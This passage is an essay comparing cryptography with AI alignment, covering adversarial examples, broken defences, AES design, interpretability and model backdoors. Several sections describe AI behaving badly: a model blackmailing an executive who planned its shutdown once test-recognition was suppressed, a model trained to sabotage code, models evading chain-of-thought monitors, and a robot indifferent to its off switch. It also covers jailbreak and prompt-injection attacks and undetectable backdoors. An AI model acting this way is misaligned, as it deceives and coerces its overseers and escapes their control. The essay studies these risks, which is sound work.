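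Some critics think that security work also rewards exaggeration. People soon forget a warning about an attack that never comes, but they remember when an expert dismissed an attack that later succeeded, so it is safer for experts to list every conceivable danger. People also notice systems that fail more than they notice systems that keep working.

Cryptographers partly remedy this by asking for an attack that others can check. Beullens, for example, showed that Rainbow was weak with an attack that could recover a key on a laptop. Programmers take some flaws seriously before anyone has exploited them, such as bugs that corrupt a computer's memory, but only because similar bugs have led to so many real attacks. Alignment researchers agree much less about which odd behaviours are early signs of something dangerous. Pope made a related point about expertise. Breaking systems demonstrates skill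 in computer security because it is clear when a system is broken, but in alignment this is often unclear.

By 2025, critics were complaining that the whole case for expecting disaster from AI rests on analogies. Yudkowsky has himself warned against arguing by analogy. In 2008 he mocked people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they were massively parallel and complicated, like the brain. He wrote that two things that share one property need not share any other. By the same standard, the fact that cryptographers and alignment researchers both worry about a search for weaknesses doesn't show that their problems are alike in other ways.

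Cryptographers can justify trust in a cipher partly because they have a precise definition of a break, a way to make attacks exponentially harder with little extra effort, and an attacker who is separate from the thing they are defending. If alignment lacks these features, cryptographic methods may not work there, however similar the dangers are.

### Is there a precise specification?

Cryptographers can define what counts as breaking a scheme before they design it. In one such definition, an attacker plays a game and wins by telling two encrypted messages apart. Judging whether the attacker has won doesn't require knowing what the messages mean or whether anyone would mind if they leaked.

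Yudkowsky's talk shows how much harder it is to write down what people want, even for a simple chore. A robot that has to fill a cauldron scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Its owner would use those scores too, but would add −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000 for a death, "and a whole lot more". Suppose that fetching one more bucket would raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, with a 1 per cent risk of a flood. The robot's expected score goes up by 0.0009, so it fetches the bucket. The owner gains the same 0.0009 but loses an expected 0.1 from the flood risk, more than a hundred times as much.

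The obvious repairs have flaws of their own:

- *Penalise the robot for each part of the world it affects.* Every particle exerts gravity on every other, so a robot that understands physics will conclude that it affects everything whatever it does.
- *Penalise it for making the world differ from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.* A robot that cures a patient's cancer then has a reason to make sure the patient still dies.
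- *Give it an off switch and a bonus for being switched off, equal to whatever it loses by stopping.* The robot no longer has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the switch, but it doesn't mind disconnecting the switch either.

Researchers could find these flaws because the proposals were precise, much as cryptanalysts could attack Magenta once they had its specification. Yudkowsky values formal proposals for this reason. When someone pointed out what AIXI would do, nobody could claim that its definition meant something else.

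Pope doubts that developers need a complete list of what people want. Today's large models first learn from huge amounts of text, and this influences how they fill the gaps in later instructions. He cites experiments with the language model RoBERTa. When researchers trained it on a few ambiguous examples, it tended to learn shortcuts, but it was more likely to learn the grammatical rule they had in mind if it had first had enough general training. A model that has absorbed common sense might likewise interpret an instruction to fill a cauldron as ruling out causing a flood.

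*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) sets a similarly modest target, defining alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. That is probably easier to achieve than a complete theory of human values. But people still have to judge what is reasonable in each case, and they will sometimes disagree. Alignment researchers can recognise many clear failures, but they have no test of success as exact as the cryptographer's game.

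### Is there anything like key length?

Switching from a 128-bit AES key to a 256-bit one increases the number of encryption rounds from 10 to 14. Encryption then takes roughly 40 per cent more work, while brute force takes 2^128 times as much. Because of this imbalance, someone with a phone can protect a message from a government with a supercomputer. This protection also holds against attackers far cleverer than the cipher's designer, unless they find an attack faster than brute force.

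No known alignment method has a setting like this. Developers can add more examples of good behaviour or more human checking, but nobody can say that doubling either makes a dangerous failure a million times less likely. Spending more on training may also not help, because a more capable system may get better at finding loopholes in its instructions as well as at understanding them.

Exponential growth can work against the developer. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of situations in which a system has to behave well, and each extra bit of output doubles the number of things it can output. Yudkowsky suggests that if anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence, they might do it by building a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable, and letting it emit just 20 bits at controlled times. That leaves about a million possible outputs. A machine allowed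 to write a single page of text has more possible outputs than there are atoms in the universe, and some of them might persuade a reader to do something disastrous.

He therefore doesn't think developers should plan to win such a contest. Human brains are complicated, poorly understood systems with no security guarantees, so any smarter-than-human adversary that can show people information could probably manipulate them. He thinks security against a superintelligence is unobtainable, and that people would struggle to know if they had it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is more optimistic, and one of its theses is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

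### Is the system its own attacker?

A cipher doesn't care who reads the message. An AI system might come to work against its developers, and they would then be trying to secure the same thing they need protection from. It isn't the only possible source of trouble, however:

| What is searching | What it might find | Nearest equivalent in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile user | A prompt that gets past the safeguards | An ordinary attacker |
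| Another AI system | A way to exploit this one | An ordinary attacker |
| The training process | A network that scores well for the wrong reasons | None |
| An AI system with the stated goal | A harmful way to reach it | None |
| An AI system with a different goal | A way to deceive or escape its overseers | An insider who may know the key |

Cryptography fits AI alignment most closely when the attackers are users or other AI systems. Developers can write an ordinary threat model for these attacks, and they need one even if Pope is right about training. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes this argument for a world with optimisers much more powerful than the system in question. Developers must then make the system do what its owner wants and also stop the more powerful optimisers from exploiting it.

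A threat model is harder to write when the system itself is the attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the enemy to know everything except the key, but it is hard to say what the key would be in alignment. Developers might keep secret which tasks are tests, but a capable system may be able to guess, and developers can't replace that secret as easily as a cryptographic key.

Developers help to decide what the attacker wants, an advantage that cryptographers lack because they can't make an eavesdropper lose interest in a message. Yudkowsky's first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to do harm, and he treats barriers around it as a precaution in case that fails. He proposes to judge a design by asking whether the AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything, so a design fails if it is safe only because the AI is too weak to do damage.

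Developers can ask this question about AIXI because they can read its goal in its definition. They can't look up a neural network's goal, and they can't give the network unlimited power to see what it would do.

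## Is defending neural networks like early cryptography?

An *image classifier* is a simple kind of neural network that names what a picture shows. Researchers have attacked and defended image classifiers in public for more than a decade, so the results can be compared with the history of ciphers. Around 2013, researchers discovered that they could make a good classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that a leading model had labelled correctly with 88 per cent confidence. After a faint alteration, the same model labelled it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence.

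An input altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. Carlini admits that nobody profits from making a model label a cat as guacamole, but researchers were worried because a model could do well on ordinary pictures and still fail whenever somebody wanted it to.

### How to find an adversarial example

In gradient descent, engineers calculate how a small change to each of a network's internal numbers would affect its error, and adjust every number in the direction that reduces it. An attacker makes nearly the same calculation, but leaves the network alone and changes the picture:

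1. For each colour value of each pixel, he calculates whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error.
2. He moves every value a small step in the harmful direction.
3. If a value is now further from the original than the rules allow, he moves it back to the limit.
4. He repeats these steps until the network gives a wrong answer.

The threat model includes limits on what the attacker can do. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the attacker can usually change each color value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

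Random noise of the same size does much less damage. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose a classifier scales them to between 0 and 1, then adds half of them and subtracts the rest. If each value changes by 8/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1.7. If an attacker chooses every direction, the changes all add up, and the total shifts by about 96. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to such small changes in a similar enough way for the attack to work.

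This surprised Carlini, because a security researcher can't find the bugs in an ordinary program with such a routine calculation. As he puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," so defences should be easy to check.

### The broken defences

Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. The following year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These defences were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but had no mathematical guarantee. The three researchers reduced six of them to about zero accuracy and partly broke a seventh.

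All seven defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*. One of the ICLR defences, for example, replaced each brightness value with a row of ten ones and zeros, so that 0.13 became 1100000000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker can't calculate which direction increases the error. The adversarial examples still exist, and he can find them by replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation in his calculation.

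Carlini expected to find better defences two years later. He and three colleagues spent two months on thirteen newer ones and broke them all. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he says the defences failed in much the same way as before, although their designers had argued at length in their papers that they were free of this flaw.

In 2024 a leading security conference accepted a defence called Sabre. Its paper claimed more than 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits even if the attacker could change every pixel by half the range from black to white. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points out that this is impossible. Such an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and nobody can guess which of ten digits a grey square used to be more than 10 per cent of the time. On another data set, the Sabre paper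 reported 83 per cent accuracy without an attack and 94 per cent under attack.

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to zero after he changed one line of its evaluation code. Sabre's designers revised the code three times, and each time a similarly small change defeated the defence on CIFAR-10. The last version labelled 92 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on some of those pictures, accuracy rose to 100 per cent. He reasoned that steps in the opposite direction should lower it, so he added a minus sign to reverse them, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

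### Why designers misjudged their own defences

Machine-learning researchers normally measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test examples. Like random tests of a program, this reveals little about how the model will perform against an attacker. Testing a defence therefore requires an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defence.

Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a detector from his own group. The detector runs a classifier on both the original picture and a simplified copy, for instance one with fewer shades of grey, and flags the picture if the two outputs differ too much. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2 per cent of successful adversarial examples that were made without taking the detector into account. An adaptive attacker, who also tried to keep the two outputs close together, succeeded up to 68 per cent of the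 time when there was no limit on how much he could alter the picture.

Sabre's designers said they had understood "adaptive" to mean trying several existing attacks on each picture and keeping the most successful one. They left attacks tailored to Sabre itself for future work. But once a defence is public, its designers can't control which attacks other people use.

Better definitions don't solve the whole problem. Ten of the thirteen papers that Carlini's group studied in 2020 included adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak. Schneier's law applies here, and Athalye and colleagues quote it when they advise learning to break defences before building them.

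Carlini also blames the way research is organised. In early 2020, he estimated that each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, more than the few qualified reviewers could check. A researcher who has spent six months building a defence also has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave nothing to publish. In the AES competition, by contrast, rival teams gained by breaking one another's ciphers. By 2024, Carlini was offering to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence paper at a top security conference before he did.

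### Before Shannon

In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini argues that research on defending neural networks is less advanced than cryptography was in the 1990s, when the search for AES began. He calls it "crypto pre-Shannon". In 1949 Claude Shannon defined what it would mean for a ciphertext to reveal nothing about the message, and proved what a cipher needs to achieve this. Earlier cryptographers had ingenious ciphers and attacks, but no theory for determining whether a cipher was secure.

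One of Carlini's two reasons is a scale that he credits to David Evans:

| Field | Attacker's chance against a good defence | Chance at which the defence counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1, or one half | 2^0, or certainty |

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker's chance of success rises from one in 2^128 to one in 2^127, whereas a learned defence counts as a success if it works about half the time.

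The scale is only rough. Taken literally, it would class AES itself as broken, since the best attack on AES-128 takes about 2^126 steps. The figures also measure different things. A cipher's figure is the chance that a single guess at the key is right, while a classifier's is the share of pictures on which a competent attacker succeeds, and an attacker who fails on one picture can often try another. Still, the gap is so large that correcting for these differences would hardly reduce it.

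Carlini's other reason concerns how to measure an alteration. He shows altered images that are all the same distance from an original by a standard measure, presumably to argue that the measure doesn't match what people see.

*A crisis in adversarial machine learning* contrasts defences for neural networks with shared-key ciphers such as AES, which it calls "basically perfect". Cryptographers produced AES in under six years, whereas machine-learning researchers, after a longer effort, were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. The comparison slightly favours cryptographers, because they had been studying DES for twenty years before the AES competition began. But DES, despite its short key, had held up far better than these defences.

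### What has improved

One method, *adversarial training*, survived the attacks of 2018. Engineers alter each training picture to fool the current version of the network, then train the network to label the altered picture correctly. Athalye and colleagues couldn't break a strong version of this method on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training was the only entry when Carlini listed the kinds of defence that worked.

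Researchers have also agreed on a common test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack on each model and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It excludes most designs that tend to obscure gradients. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* preserves the scores from 2020, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list newer ones:

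| Model | CIFAR-10 pictures labelled correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model with no defence | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 44.04% |
| Best in November 2020 | 65.87% |
| Best from 2023 | 71.07% |
| Best from 2024 | 73.71% |

The best figure in RobustBench's own table is still 73.71 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's models for this test all date from 2024 or earlier, and gives 75.28 per cent for another model, which the table lists at 73.10. A preprint from September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claims 76.63 per cent for a model that makes random choices as it runs. RobustBench doesn't accept such models, because randomness often makes attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust.

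Making a model robust also makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Even the best robust model gets about 6 per cent of them wrong, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, and it shrinks to under 8 points when he compares similar models.

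Larger models and more data improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the 73.71 per cent model on 300 million artificial pictures. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

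Designers have also become better at testing their own work. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, noticed that his defence would obscure gradients, so a standard test would overstate its strength. He built an attack that works around this problem, the kind of check that Sabre lacked.

### A guarantee with a radius

A few defences come with a proof. The best known is *randomised smoothing*, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a tight guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. No attacker can change that answer with an alteration smaller than

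R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the noise strength, pA is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, and pB is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 99 per cent becomes 2.326 and 1 per cent becomes −2.326. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

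The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so the classifier can't treat the two groups very differently. At worst, an alteration of size d lowers the winner's position on the bell curve by d/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. An alteration of size 1 moves each position by 2. The winner falls from 2.326 to 0.326, which is 63 per cent of the copies, and the runner-up rises to 37 per cent. They draw level when the alteration reaches

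R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

This guarantee covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. Unlike a security reduction, it doesn't assume that some mathematical problem is hard. (In practice the defender estimates pA and pB from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error.)

But a radius of 1.16 is modest, because an attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, as the usual rules allow, alters the picture by 1.74. Stronger noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the pictures through it. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer will stay the same, not whether it was right.

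Carlini nevertheless said the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs. He credited a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise, and jokingly described a contest between that model and six years of research into specially trained networks.

### Twelve defences for language models

The same contest has moved to chatbots. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections.

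Most of the twelve defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people defeated every defence they were set. On a selected group of tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

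Nasr and colleagues think researchers tested these defences less rigorously than image researchers had tested theirs ten years earlier. They tested many of the defences only against fixed lists of old attacks, without adapting the attacks to each defence.

The study tested whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop careless attackers, although combining several filters didn't stop their own attacks. They also distinguish a defence that takes a day of computing to break from a cipher, which no available amount of computing can break. The twelve defences were mostly research designs, so the results don't directly measure the strength of the layered safeguards that companies have opened to public challenge.

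### Is text easier to defend?

At Carlini's talk, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave suggested that text might prove easier to defend than images. An image classifier may take in a million numbers, and an attacker can finely adjust each one. A prompt might contain a thousand words or parts of words, each from a list of about 100,000. Carlini agreed that this could make a defence much easier to build.

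The number of possible inputs gives little support to this hope. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An attacker who can change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels has at most about 10^3,780 images to choose from. That limit keeps the altered image close to the original, while someone writing to a chatbot can usually type anything.

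Attacks are harder to calculate for text than for images, because an attacker can't change a word by a small fraction. This also makes defences harder to judge. Carlini says he can find out within two days whether an image defence works, but that nobody knows how to do this for a language model. An automated attack on a language model may fail because the attack is poor, even if the defence is weak. It is also harder to define when a defence has failed, because no exact formula identifies every answer that would help somebody build a bomb.

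### A missing theory, or the wrong question

The phrase "pre-Shannon" implies that a theory is on its way, but some mathematical results suggest that no theory could solve the problem in its present form. Evans lists theorems from 2018 showing that, for idealised high-dimensional data, even a fairly accurate classifier has an error close to most inputs. Real photographs aren't distributed like this idealised data, so the results may not apply to them. A small child can also tell a cat from guacamole, which suggests that a much better classifier is possible.

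Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers pictures that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy on attacked pictures levels off at about 90 per cent. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A model could score 100 per cent only by giving the original label even when a sensible person would disagree with it. From their calculations, they predict that networks' accuracy will also level off near 90 per cent, however large the networks become.

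The current definition of success is therefore precise but slightly wrong, and a better one might help. Cryptographers have changed definitions before. Shannon's perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message, so most modern encryption uses a weaker definition that considers only attackers with limited computing power. The weaker definition works because cipher designers know how to make attacks take an exponential amount of computation, which nobody knows how to do for classifiers.

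A deeper reason for the difference may be that a cipher's designer can scramble the message until no usable pattern is left, whereas a classifier has to preserve the patterns that connect a picture with its name. An attacker can exploit any pattern the classifier uses. If so, a mature theory of robust classifiers may look more like randomised smoothing, which offers limited guarantees against limited changes, than like AES.

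Carlini wants researchers to publish defences that work against weaker but realistic attackers, instead of waiting for one that stops every attack. He advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because then "you're going to lose". One way to follow his advice would be to limit the harm an AI system can do when somebody fools it, so that safety doesn't depend on making it impossible to fool.

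## Can a neural network be made as analysable as a cipher?

Researchers mostly find out how robust a classifier is by attacking it. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen built AES from parts simple enough to calculate with, so they could say a good deal about how well it would resist attack before anyone tried. If AI developers could do the same for a neural network, they would depend less on testers thinking of the inputs that make it fail.

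### Calculating AES's resistance

AES treats a 128-bit block as a grid of 16 bytes, with four rows and four columns. Daemen and Rijmen (2003), in *AES Proposal*, describe four steps in each round:

1. Replace every byte with the matching entry in a fixed table of 256 entries, called the *S-box*.
2. Shift the rows sideways by different amounts, so that the four bytes of each column end up in four different columns.
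3. Mix the four bytes of each column together. (The last round skips this step.)
4. XOR the grid with a key for that round, which the cipher derives from the main key.

A differential attack, like those on MD5 and SHA-1, depends on predicting how a difference between two inputs will spread. In AES, the S-box is the only step whose effect on the difference is uncertain. XORing both inputs with the same key leaves the difference unchanged, and the attacker can calculate exactly how shifting rows and mixing columns change it.

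The S-box is small enough to check completely. For any input difference and output difference, at most 4 of the 256 possible input bytes produce that combination, so a guess at the output difference is right with probability at most 4/256, or 2^-6. An S-box is *active* if the two texts differ in its input byte. A *trail* is a full set of these guesses from round to round, and it succeeds only if the guess at every active S-box is right.

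The mixing step ensures that there are many active S-boxes. If a column contains any difference, the differing bytes before and after mixing add up to at least five, so a single differing byte always spreads to all four. The attacker's cheapest trails over four rounds look like this:

| Round | Active S-boxes | Effect of shifting and mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The difference fills one column |
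| 2 | 4 | The four bytes move to separate columns, and the difference fills the grid |
| 3 | 16 | At best for the attacker, one differing byte remains in each column |
| 4 | 4 | |

That makes 25, and no trail has fewer. Any column that contains a difference when round 2 mixes it has at least five differing bytes, counting those before and after mixing. The shifts bring those bytes from different columns and send them on to different columns, so the columns with differences at the start of round 2 and those at the start of round 4 number at least five in total. Each of these columns came out of a mixing step and accounts for at least five active S-boxes in the two rounds around that step, which gives at least 25 over the four rounds.

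The probability of any trail over four rounds is then at most (2^-6)^25, or 2^-150. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have a given difference, so an attacker who tried them all would have at most about one chance in eight million (2^-23) of finding one that follows the trail. AES-128 has ten rounds, and the bound is already 2^-300 over eight. Daemen and Rijmen derived a similar bound for linear cryptanalysis, which looks for combinations of input and output bits that agree slightly more often than they would by chance.

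### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to a single trail, but many trails can start and end with the same differences, and a pair that follows any of them is equally useful to the attacker. Their combined probability can be significantly higher than that of any single trail, as Daemen and Rijmen note in *AES and the Wide Trail Design Strategy*. The figure of 2^-150 is also an average over keys. For a particular key, the number of pairs that follow a trail must be a whole number, so a few keys must give the trail a higher probability than the average.

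Other attacks don't use trails. In a *saturation attack*, the attacker encrypts 256 texts that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value once. After three rounds, the 256 values in each position of the grid still XOR to zero. The attacker guesses one byte of the fourth round's key, works backwards through that round, and checks whether the resulting values XOR to zero. Only about one wrong guess in 256 passes. This breaks four rounds of AES with about 512 chosen texts, even though no trail over those rounds has a probability above 2^-150.

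Daemen and Rijmen knew this because they had helped invent the attack. They could extend it to six rounds with about 2^72 steps, so they assumed an attacker could break six rounds and added four more. The bound also assumes that both texts are encrypted with the same key, so it didn't rule out the later attack on AES-256 that used several related keys.

### Why designers explain their constants

Daemen and Rijmen designed AES and gave a reason for every number in it. The S-box starts from a published formula, which inverts each byte in a number system with 256 elements. Because an attacker might exploit the formula's simple algebra, they added a second step to complicate it. They chose a constant in that step so that no byte is replaced by itself or by the same byte with every bit flipped.

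The designers could also calculate how a different table would affect security. A randomly chosen table typically has a worst-case probability of 2^-5 to 2^-4 instead of 2^-6, which would weaken the four-round bound to between 2^-125 and 2^-100. They considered even a table like this good enough, given the number of rounds, and offered to replace theirs if anyone suspected a trapdoor.

Unexplained constants in a cryptographic design lead people to suspect a deliberate weakness. That suspicion was probably justified for Dual_EC_DRBG, but it can be unfair. The designers of DES kept the reasons for their tables secret, and critics wondered for years whether the NSA had weakened them. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had chosen the tables to resist differential attacks, which they knew about before anyone had published them.

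Adding parts to a cipher without a reason can make it weaker. Yudkowsky's example is the *reflector* of the German Enigma machine, which encrypted letters by sending current through a set of turning wheels. From 1926, a reflector at the end of the wheels sent the current back through them by another route. This doubled the number of substitutions, but current could never return along the wire it came in on, so no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who expected a certain 20-letter phrase could slide it along the ciphertext and reject any position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the ciphertext. That eliminated about 54 per cent of the wrong positions.

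Yudkowsky is right about the reflector's flaw, but the history doesn't quite fit his lesson that adding another gear often makes a cipher easier to break. Designers added the reflector for convenience, so that operators could encrypt and decrypt with the same settings. The German army also added a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters and made the machine much harder to break. The Polish mathematicians who first broke the army's version, in 1932, benefited from poor operating procedures and from key settings that a German spy had sold to the French. The reflector is better evidence that designers should work out how each part affects security, whatever its purpose.

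### Weights that nobody chose

Engineers can explain why they chose a neural network's general design, its training examples and the score it is trained to improve. But gradient descent sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and all anyone can say about a particular weight is that its value helped to improve that score. A large network also has nothing like a cipher's S-box, which is small enough to check completely and can be used to calculate a bound for the whole cipher.

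Interpretability researchers try to work out why a network behaves as it does after it has been trained. This is hard partly because a single neuron in an ordinary network often takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this during training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models.

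They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed as much of each network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching type of quotation mark. An early neuron detects any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model can still do the task when every neuron outside the circuit is disabled, but does it badly when only the circuit is removed.

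Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had predicted the failure from the circuit's design, as a cryptanalyst would, without searching through random inputs.

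But the researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They suggest training a sparse counterpart of an existing model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. They also admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

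*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. This is the closest that neural networks have come to the justified constants in AES, although AES's designers had reasons for the constants before they chose them.

### Words the model hasn't written

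Anthropic has had some success with full-sized models. Its researchers describe a method called the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculate which pattern of internal activity, on average over 1,000 sample texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes.

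Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a Claude model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to work out its answer.

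The lens also revealed a problem with a safety test. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the scenario. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising the test. In another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "fraud" even when the model's answers looked ordinary.

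These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 25 concepts are active at a time. The lens misses many concepts that don't correspond to a single vocabulary item, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The researchers themselves call it approximate and incomplete. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a publicly available model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

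Developers have a good reason to investigate if "fraud" shows up in a reading, but they learn much less from its absence, because the relevant activity may be somewhere the lens can't detect. The bound on AES covers every possible trail, including those nobody has examined. No interpretability method yet provides that kind of coverage for a large model.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers can more easily look for bad intentions by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes for itself while working on a problem. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a model card that reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour this way, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra did worse than its predecessor,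 GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of output.

OpenAI says that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. It found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These results are reassuring about Astra's behaviour in tests, but the blackmail scenario shows why developers also want to know the reasons for good behaviour.

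Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

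Cipher designers have less reason than AI developers to give up analysability for performance. Rijndael was both simple to analyse and fast. AI developers currently have to give up a lot of performance to make a model analysable, as sparse models show, and their customers mostly pay for capability.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Even complete access to a network's weights may not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it very slightly. Shafi Goldwasser, who had helped to define secure encryption in the 1980s, and her three co-authors proved two results about whether the bank could find out:

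- If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.
- For certain simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. For one kind of network these are problems about lattices, like those behind NIST's post-quantum standards.

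Both results are security reductions that favour the attacker. Anyone who could reliably detect the backdoor could also forge signatures or solve the hard problem. The results also limit what a robustness test can show, because a classifier that resists all adversarial examples could be indistinguishable from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several defences that don't require finding the backdoor, but none is complete. The trainer could prove that it ran an agreed training procedure honestly, with random numbers it didn't control. This doesn't work well if the client is paying for the trainer's expertise and has no agreed procedure to check. The client could train the model a little further, but backdoors based on signatures can survive that. Adding noise to inputs, as in randomised smoothing, helps only if the client knows roughly how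 large the attacker's changes will be.

However, these theorems concern a malicious trainer, while most alignment researchers worry that an honest developer will accidentally train a model to have the wrong goal. Nothing in the proofs suggests that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic backdoor, and the result about full access covers much simpler networks than those behind chatbots.

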